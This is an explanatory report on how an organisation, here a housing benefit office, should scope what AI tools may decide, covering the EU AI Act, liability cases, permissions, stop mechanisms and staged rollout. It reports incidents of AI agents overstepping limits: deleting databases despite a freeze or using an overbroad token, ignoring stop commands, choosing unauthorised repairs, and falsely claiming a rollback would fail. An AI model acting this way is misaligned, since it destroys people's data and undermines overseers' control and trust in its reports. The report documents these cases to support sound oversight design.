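The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, and the listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses it. The provider sets the intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define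 as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Advertisements, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

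Suppose the benefit office is in the EU and bought its tool only to mark mismatches. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, so the supplier might reasonably have treated the tool as not high-risk. If the manager then sets it to refuse claims, the office has changed the tool's purpose and made it high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the office becomes the provider and takes on duties written for a software company, including technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

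The original supplier must normally help by providing documents, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the office access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The office would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information it needs to carry them out. This exception is fair to a supplier that gave a clear warning, and it gives the office a strong reason to read the contract before extending the tool's use.

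### Human oversight and the postponed dates

A provider of a high-risk system must also design it so that people can supervise it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not specify how many errors they must catch, although people often miss a system's errors even when they have the power to correct them.

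The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category because it doesn't change what the system is for. For employment decisions, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) emphasises the system's actual influence, whoever formally decides. This prevents an employer from avoiding the rules by having a manager sign every rejection that the software recommends.

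These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. These dates won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

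High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Under the European Commission's draft, however, public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefit office that introduced a high-risk system next year could still run it for more than two years before having to comply. In the meantime, it would have to obey other laws, including EU data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people.

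### General-purpose models

All these rules work best when a system has one purpose that its maker can describe and test. A language model can draft a letter, interpret a tenancy agreement and recommend a refusal in one conversation. Its maker can't list every use in advance, and a clerk can change the use by typing a different question.

The European Commission's draft tries to solve this by looking at how providers present their products. If a provider offers a model for a broad range of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the model's intended purpose, especially where the model is capable of them and the provider could foresee them. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. For example, a provider could not rely on terms that ban benefit decisions if its brochure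 shows a welfare officer using the model to approve claims.

That is a sensible way to stop providers from avoiding responsibility, but it doesn't establish what a model does well. A model might still answer a clerk who asked for a benefit decision, even if its provider had excluded such decisions in every document. A provider that accepted responsibility for every high-risk use would have the enormous job of testing them all. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

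Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can become its provider, just as it can with a single-purpose tool. This puts the provider's duties on the organisation that knows how the system is being used, but that organisation may not realise it has made the change. For example, a clerk can start asking a chatbot which claims to refuse without modifying any software or signing a contract, and the manager may hear of it only after a tenant complains.

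### Responsibility for what a chatbot tells people

Courts can hold an organisation responsible for a system's mistakes without any special law on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt, a passenger, had asked the chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and it replied that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

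Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the company's website and the company had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

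The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement by a chatbot that could not issue a refund itself. An agent that spends money or signs contracts raises harder questions, such as whether a company must honour an absurdly generous deal that a customer tricked its agent into making.

A later US case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), concerned software with more influence over the outcome. A federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts on their behalf, if they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. This early ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated. It suggests that a supplier may share responsibility when its product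 takes over part of a decision.

### Lessons from administrative law

Governments have long experience of giving power to experts whom they can't fully check. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the judges who review it. It may also drift from its purpose, for example by favouring the industry it regulates. An AI system can present both problems. The paper is mainly about using AI to govern AI, such as setting the point at which a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities, but the comparison applies to other institutions too.

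When the US Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and it must be explicit if it is handing over a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that some decisions about AI, such as its autonomous use by the military, might likewise need human design or close human instruction. American courts have accepted very vague principles and have not struck down a law for lacking one since the 1930s, so an institution should set tighter limits on its AI than the courts demand of Congress. An instruction to "process claims in the public interest" might satisfy a court but would hardly restrict the benefit office's tool.

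In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' own readings of unclear laws that they administer. By analogy, an AI agent should not have the final say on the limits of its own authority. The agent in Anthropic's shop offered an employee a security job, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

Agencies must also give reasons, which lets judges review decisions whose technical merits they can't assess. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court examined an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that the automatic belts would do much good, because people could detach them. The Court overturned the decision partly because the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags, a gap the Court could identify without working out the safest design for a car. Lawyers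 call this close examination of an agency's reasoning "hard look" review. A supervisor in the benefit office could question a refusal in a similar way, for example by asking why the system ignored an employer's letter, without redoing the whole assessment.

The agency's reasons must be the ones it acted on, so it can't invent a better justification afterwards. This standard is difficult for a language model to meet because its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings, together with monitoring of their written reasoning, could eventually provide a stronger guarantee than human officials give. The AbstentionBench experiments offer some support for this. Reasoning models often wrote down doubts before giving a definite answer, so a reviewer who read the reasoning would have had grounds to object. But written reasoning can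 omit whatever most affected the answer.

Agencies usually publish proposed rules and invite comments, because the people affected may know things that the experts don't. The benefit office could publish its proposed rule for ordering the queue and ask tenants and advice charities to comment. They might point out that an eviction hearing can come only days after a tenant learns of it, so an office that reorders the queue once a month could act too late.

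The comparison is weak where punishment matters. A legislature can question an agency's head, cut its budget or abolish it, and officials who care about their careers will try to avoid this. An AI system has no career to lose, so the institution and its managers have to bear the consequences. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves detailed delegation rules to later work.

### Should some decisions stay with people however accurate a system is?

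One argument for keeping certain decisions with people applies even if people are no better at making them. When the office refuses a claim, it uses public power against a particular tenant and owes her a reason she can dispute. The system's 99% accuracy rate isn't such a reason, because it has nothing to do with her payslips. The office also owes her a person who can listen, change the decision and answer for carelessness, because software can reprocess her claim but can't take responsibility for a mistake.

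Article 26 of the AI Act bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because a biometric system picked that person out of recorded footage, however accurate the system is.

A more accurate decision may serve people better than a human one. A tenant who loses her home through a clerk's mistake gains little from the fact that a person made the decision. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, a simulation suggested that following an algorithm's predictions could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Many of the people who would have gone free might have chosen release over a judge's personal attention. Officials' stated reasons are also not always their real ones, and Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are.

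Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 claims and a system wrongly refuses 20. If half of the wrongly refused tenants win an appeal, 40 still go without money under the clerks and 10 under the system. Anyone who insists on human decisions has to justify wrongly leaving 30 more tenants without money.

American law on fair procedure partly supports the reply. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose against the government's costs, and considered how far a hearing would reduce the risk of error. By that reasoning, a more accurate system weakens the case for a hearing. Defenders of human decisions can answer that a hearing has value even when it doesn't change the decision, because the institution has to face the person it is refusing.

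The two sides conflict less than they appear to, because an institution can be held responsible for a decision that no employee made, as Air Canada was. The office could let an accurate system decide a claim and still provide a specific reason, an appeal to a person and a named official responsible for the results. The need for accountability is a strong reason to require all three, but a weaker reason to have a clerk make every decision.

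This objection is stronger against a fraud score that combines hundreds of facts about a tenant. The score might be accurate, but the office owes her a reason she can contest, and it can't give her one if nobody can explain the score in those terms. Accuracy is also a weak reply to the objection when the system orders the queue, because the office has no correct order to measure accuracy against.

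## How should an organisation decide what a system may decide?

Regulators can make the benefit office state what its tool is for, but the office still has to work out what to say. It can split the job into separate decisions, rate each one and set the tool's authority over it. It also needs a named person in charge, software that enforces the limits, and a rule for widening them as evidence comes in.

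### Splitting the job

"Process housing benefit claims" is too broad a task to authorise, because it covers decisions with very different consequences. Even refusing a claim for a missing document involves several decisions. Someone has to establish that the document is missing, that the tenant had a fair chance to send it and that no exception applies, and then record the reason. The tool has shown competence only at establishing that a document is missing.

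The Google DeepMind framework *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule for how far to split a task, called contract-first decomposition. The organisation may hand over a task only if it has a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the organisation splits the task further.

The rule works well for refusals but only partly for the queue. A clerk can check the date of an eviction hearing, the size of the arrears and the number of children in a household. Dividing the decision further won't make it possible to check how much weight each fact deserves, so people have to decide that.

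The office can test its list by tracing everything staff did with 20 recent claims. Clerks often do things that nobody wrote down, such as ringing a tenant the day before a deadline. If the tool took over the deadlines and these calls weren't on the list, they would stop.

### Rating each decision

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task. Five are especially useful for setting a system's remit. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, and verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. Contextuality is how much outside information the task needs, and how sensitive that information is. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference rather than fact.

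A public office needs to adapt the test of whether a task is reversible. Tomašev and colleagues give flagging a database entry as an example of a reversible task and sending an external email as an example of an irreversible one. A clerk can delete a fraud flag in a second, but can't undo the weeks a tenant spent without money while an investigator followed it up. The office should therefore rate a task's reversibility by how far it can undo the effect on the tenant, not the change to the file.

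One example of a subjective task is designing a logo, where a client can look at drafts and ask for changes. Redrafting won't settle the order of the queue, because tenants' interests conflict. For the fifth rating, the office should ask whether the people affected disagree about the aim.

Two clerks and a tenants' adviser could rate each decision separately before discussing it. If they disagree about the harm, one of them may know of a case the others haven't seen, whereas disagreement about the aim is evidence that the aim is disputed.

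The framework is an untested design proposal, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents hire other agents. It gives the office useful questions but no evidence about which decisions a system should be allowed to make.

### Five levels of authority

The office can then choose one of five levels for each decision:

| Level | What the tool does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Nothing that staff can see | Decide without it |
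| Inform | Shows facts from the file | Weigh the facts and decide |
| Recommend | Proposes a decision | Make their own decision and give their own reasons |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves | Check each action and approve or reject it |
| Act with later review | Acts at once | Check a sample afterwards and correct mistakes |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, sets out a similar scale with four levels, from an agent that proposes actions for a human to review to one that acts while a human observes. The framework also separates an agent's action-space, meaning the actions its tools and permissions make possible, from its autonomy in choosing how to reach a goal. For example, an office could let an agent plan its own search of a file without letting it change the file.

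Averaging the five ratings would be a mistake, because a decision that is easy to check could still cost someone a home. A safer method is to let the worst rating set a ceiling:

- If a mistake could do serious or lasting harm, or the decision needs information that the tool lacks, the tool can act only after approval.
- If staff can't readily check the result, the tool can only recommend, because an approver would have nothing to check.
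- If the people affected disagree about the aim, the tool can only inform, because a recommendation would already favour one side.
- If nobody has tested the tool on the task, it has no role.

### The benefit office's remit

Applied to the tool's present job and the manager's three proposals, this method gives four different answers:

| | Marking mismatches | Flagging fraud | Refusing claims for missing documents | Ordering the queue |
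|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Low | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Can the office undo it? | Yes | Partly | Only if the money arrives in time | Often not |
| Can a clerk check it? | Yes, against the payslip | Not without an investigation | Yes, against the file | No, there is no agreed right order |
| Outside information needed | Little | A lot, including intent | Some, including possible exceptions | A lot |
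| Dispute over aims | Little | Some | Little | Great |
| Highest authority | Act with later review | Recommend | Act after approval | Inform |
| Authority today | Act with later review, scans only | None | None | None |

**Document checking** is the only decision the tool has been validated for, and only on scans. The tool can mark files by itself while clerks check a sample. A clerk should approve each letter asking a tenant for missing documents, even though sending these letters looks like a small extension of the tool's work. The office can't recall a letter once it has posted it, and one could be dangerous for the tenant whose partner opens her post.

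The office should not use fraud flags until it has tested them on ordinary incoming claims. Even after a successful trial, the tool should only recommend that an investigator look at a claim. A clerk's approval would add little, because the file doesn't show whether the tenant meant to deceive. The investigator has to find independent evidence, and the tenant's payments should continue in the meantime.

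Refusals are as serious as fraud flags, but if the reason is a missing document, such as a tenancy agreement, a clerk can check the file for it. After a trial, the tool could draft a refusal that names the missing document, and a clerk could read the covering letter, consider exceptions and approve or reject the draft. A refusal on other grounds, such as a suspicion that the tenant has an undeclared partner, would need a separate rating.

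The council should decide priorities. Once someone has tested that the tool reads hearing dates and arrears correctly, it can show that information to the staff who decide the order of the queue. If the council later adopts a definite rule, such as putting cases with a hearing in the next 14 days first, software could apply it, because a clerk could then check the result. The council could give the tool more authority because people had settled the aim, even if the tool had not improved.

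Any use missing from the table should count as "no role". *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, from the financial technology organisation FINOS, describes how staff might take a model trained to draft marketing emails and use it for legal advice without validating it. Defining the system's role separately for each decision makes that kind of drift easier to notice.

The office could test the table by going through its past mistakes and asking who would have had the information and the opportunity to stop each one under the new arrangement. If nobody would have had both, the tool has too much authority.

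### An owner and a way to stop

Each decision needs a named owner who can reduce the tool's authority immediately, even if the office falls behind its targets as a result. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation adds a person who has no real control, mainly to take the blame.

The owner also has to check that practice matches the remit. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, argues that an organisation's documents, staff habits and software permissions can each indicate a different decision-maker. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between documented and actual authority but has not yet validated it. More simply, the owner could compare the written remit, the tool's permissions and a log of its actions each month.

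A system can be hard to stop. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a Meta researcher who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued while she sent stop commands from her phone. It stopped only when she ended the program by hand.

The agent processed her commands only as more text. A dependable stop works outside the model, for example by cancelling its login or cutting its connection to the payment system. The office should rehearse the stop, including on a weekend, and measure the time between a clerk's first report and the tool's last action. The rehearsal should also show whether clerks can find and finish any claims the tool leaves half done.

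### Limits in prompts and limits in permissions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

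When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated a statement that it had panicked, which is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The deletion was possible because the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had working access to the live database. SaaStr points out that Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so users had to do all their work where the agent could destroy something.

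A limit written in a prompt can make an action less likely, but the model may misread it, lose it from its context or fail to follow it. If the limit is built into the database's permissions instead, it holds regardless of what the model produces, because the database rejects any command the permissions don't allow.

Replit made changes of the second kind. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company separated development databases from live ones, and that developers now have to move changes into the live database themselves. By October, Replit was also keeping deleted databases for seven days so that customers could recover them (Replit, 2025).

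If the benefit office put "never send a refusal without approval" only in the tool's instructions, the tool could still send an unapproved refusal. To enforce the rule, the office could have the case system reject any refusal that lacked a clerk's own login. The payment system could likewise reject any payment above a fixed sum unless a person had signed it.

Permissions also fail if they are too broad. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave the widest access Railway offers. Customers who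 deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately.

PocketOS's founder blamed this set-up more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

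The benefit office therefore has to check for permitted actions that would have the same result as a forbidden one. A tool that can't refuse a claim might still be able to mark it as withdrawn or change the tenant's bank details, and either would stop the tenant getting the money. Tomašev and colleagues recommend allowing access only to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, and, for high-stakes work, only for as long as the task lasts. An agent that passes work to another agent should pass on only the permissions that the work needs. The office can test these limits by having someone log in as the tool on a copy of the system and try every forbidden action.

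### When acceptable steps add up to an unapproved outcome

Even well-designed permissions usually apply to one action at a time. Huang argues that this leaves a gap, because users authorise a task and the software checks individual operations, but the harm comes from the overall outcome. Engineers at Amazon had authorised an AI tool to help with coding. It caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, a repair nobody had authorised it to choose.

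Suppose the benefit office lets an agent take three routine steps. It can ask a tenant to send a document within 14 days, mark the claim incomplete if nothing arrives, and close claims that have been incomplete for 30 days. A tenant who is in hospital for two months loses the claim. The agent has in effect refused it without a clerk's approval, although it never used the forbidden command. The tenant may not be able to appeal, because the office has issued no refusal.

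The remedy is to base the limit on the outcome, so any action that ends a claim without payment should need a clerk's approval, whatever its label in the software. The office can also count these closures each week and suspend the agent if the number rises sharply. Tomašev and colleagues note a related danger, in which someone deliberately splits a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, so an agent that screens them one at a time can't detect the purpose.

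Huang suggests a stricter test, drawn from the DeepMind framework, under which an instruction grants the agent a licence rather than defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. This is a good test for actions the office can't undo, but it is too strict for drafting letters, because a clerk can discard a bad draft even though nobody can formally specify what a good one would be.

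### What a clean record supports

A manager who sees a tool work well for months will want to give it more authority. The evidence for doing so is often weaker than it feels. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

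(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, as in the clerks' random checks. If the office handles 20,000 claims a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 200 failures a year. The office would need 3,000 cases with no failures to support a rate below 0.1%. One failure among 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

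The cases have to be independent. If all 300 claims came from one landlord who uses one tenancy form, they would be closer to a single case repeated 300 times. The office also has to fix the size of the trial in advance and count every attempt. A tool that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If the supplier tries ten versions with that failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

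The bound covers only cases like those in the trial. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The office's tool could earn a good record the same way, without any intent, because it passes difficult claims to clerks and its record covers only the rest. If the office then lets the tool decide more of the difficult claims, the old record doesn't apply to them.

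A tool has no track record on a new task, so the tool's record on payslips places no limit on how often its refusals would be wrong. By Huang's account, Replit's agent had worked acceptably for eight days before the deletion. Those days gave evidence about how well it could build an application, but very little about whether it would leave a live database alone during a freeze.

### Shadow trials, staged release and rollback

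The safest way to start collecting evidence on a new task is a shadow trial. The tool processes real incoming claims, but staff don't see its answers and nobody acts on them. Clerks decide as usual, and someone else reviews the cases where they and the tool disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. This tests the tool on the office's current mix of claims at no risk to tenants, but it can't show how clerks will behave once they see the tool's answers.

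The next step is a staged release. The office might let the tool draft refusals for a random 5% of the relevant claims, then 20%, then half. Random selection matters because a team leader who picked the claims would probably start with simple ones. To support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1% at each stage, staff have to check at least 300 cases in that stage and find no failures. IMDA recommends gradual release with continuous monitoring because nobody can anticipate every risk.

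Monitoring has to measure the tool separately from the people who correct it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the failure to do this masking. If the tool drafts 80% of refusals correctly and clerks catch 70% of its mistakes, the share of correct letters that leave the office is:

0.80 + (0.20 × 0.70) = 0.94

A manager who saw only the 94% might decide the clerks were no longer needed, and without them the rate would fall to 80%. The office should therefore keep the tool's original drafts and base any increase in the tool's authority on those. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often staff override an agent and how quickly they respond. If both the override rate and response times fall sharply, the tool may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading the drafts. The office could find out which by checking a sample of the originals.

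Before each stage, the office should decide what would send the tool back to an earlier one. For example, two wrongful refusals in a month might return it to shadow mode, and a single letter sent to an unsafe address might stop all letters. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that automatically cancel an agent's permissions when monitoring software detects something suspicious. They would let software reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but have the software stop the work or call a person if the effects are irreversible and the stakes are high.

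Going back to an earlier version of the software doesn't correct the errors the later version made. The office also needs a log of every claim the tool has handled, so that it can reopen the affected ones, and enough trained clerks to do the work while the tool is off.

### Formal models of delegated authority

Several researchers tried in 2026 to turn these choices into mathematics. Azevedo's model includes a formula for the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a target quality:

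share reviewed ≥ (target − tool's accuracy) / ((1 − tool's accuracy) × share of mistakes that reviewers catch)

With the figures above, a target of 90% requires clerks to review at least 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.70), or about 71%, of the drafts. A target of 95% is impossible, because reviewing every draft gets the office only to 94%. The formula is a quick way to rule out unworkable plans, though it assumes that clerks never make a correct draft wrong and that the drafts they review are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

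Subject to a cap for each kind of task, Azevedo's rule for allocating work delegates the most where the system is right about 75% of the time and less where it is nearly always right, because review rarely finds errors there. A task the system gets right 99% of the time would receive less than a third as much delegation as one it gets right 75% of the time. Few managers would want that, and the result depends on the cost function Azevedo chose. In the model, a system free to choose its own scope might also keep only a few easy tasks unless it is required to cover a minimum amount of work.

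In Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, authority is a weight that changes as evidence arrives:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established method's recommendation

If an AI recommends putting 60% of a fund in shares, the established method recommends 40%, and the AI's weight, α, is 0.25, the fund puts 45% in shares. The weight depends on the system's record and the risks, and Dixon does not treat the AI's stated confidence as a measure of trust. Combining recommendations this way suits investment, where an action can lie between the two, but not a refusal on principle, because the office can't refuse a quarter of a claim and pay the rest.

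Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the established method did best. The comparison scored every policy on the objective that Dixon's was designed to maximise, which makes its success less surprising.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) measured the autonomy of agents in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, but more autonomy helped companies far from the final customer and harmed those close to it. If real organisations behave similarly, giving every agent the same autonomy would be a mistake.

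These models have had little testing in real institutions. Azevedo used simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, Dixon used simulations and replayed past market data, and Trumpler and colleagues used the game. None of these tests shows whether clerks would follow such a policy under pressure, or whether tenants would fare better. Someone must also set the target quality or decide how heavily a mistake should count, and these are among the hardest things for a benefit office to agree on.

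### The cost of scoping too tightly

Giving a system too little authority also does harm, though this harm doesn't appear in incident reports. If clerks had to approve the tool's mark on each of 1,000 claims, at one minute per claim, they would spend nearly 17 hours on work that a sample could cover. Tenants would wait longer for their money. Frequent requests for approval can also make oversight worse, because people who keep approving harmless requests start approving everything. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, and suggest that for short, certain, low-stakes tasks, elaborate controls may take more resources than the task is worth.

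In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) draw a similar idea from interviews about software development with 18 senior practitioners. They propose that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and supervise it. Giving the system more authority than that creates risk, and giving it less creates needless friction. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

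Governments have so far been cautious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value. If the benefit office demands a document that never changes a decision, dropping the requirement would save more time than any tool for processing it. The guidance, as quoted in a forum post of the same title, also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

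Taken literally, that would keep agents away from all benefit claims, since every file contains bank statements. TinyFish, a software company, quotes the agencies' advice to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. This is sensible advice for an agent that can act across many systems, but a weaker objection to a single-purpose tool that reads payslips and can only add marks to a file.

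During a shadow trial, the office can measure the harm its caution causes by recording how many days the tool would have saved and how many of the clerks' mistakes it would have avoided. If the tool would have wrongly refused far fewer tenants than the clerks did, keeping it in shadow mode for another year would harm tenants. Each restriction should therefore have a review date and a note of the evidence needed to lift it. For letters asking for documents, the office might require 3,000 checked drafts with no unsafe address, and a permission setting that still sends any file with a covering letter to a clerk.
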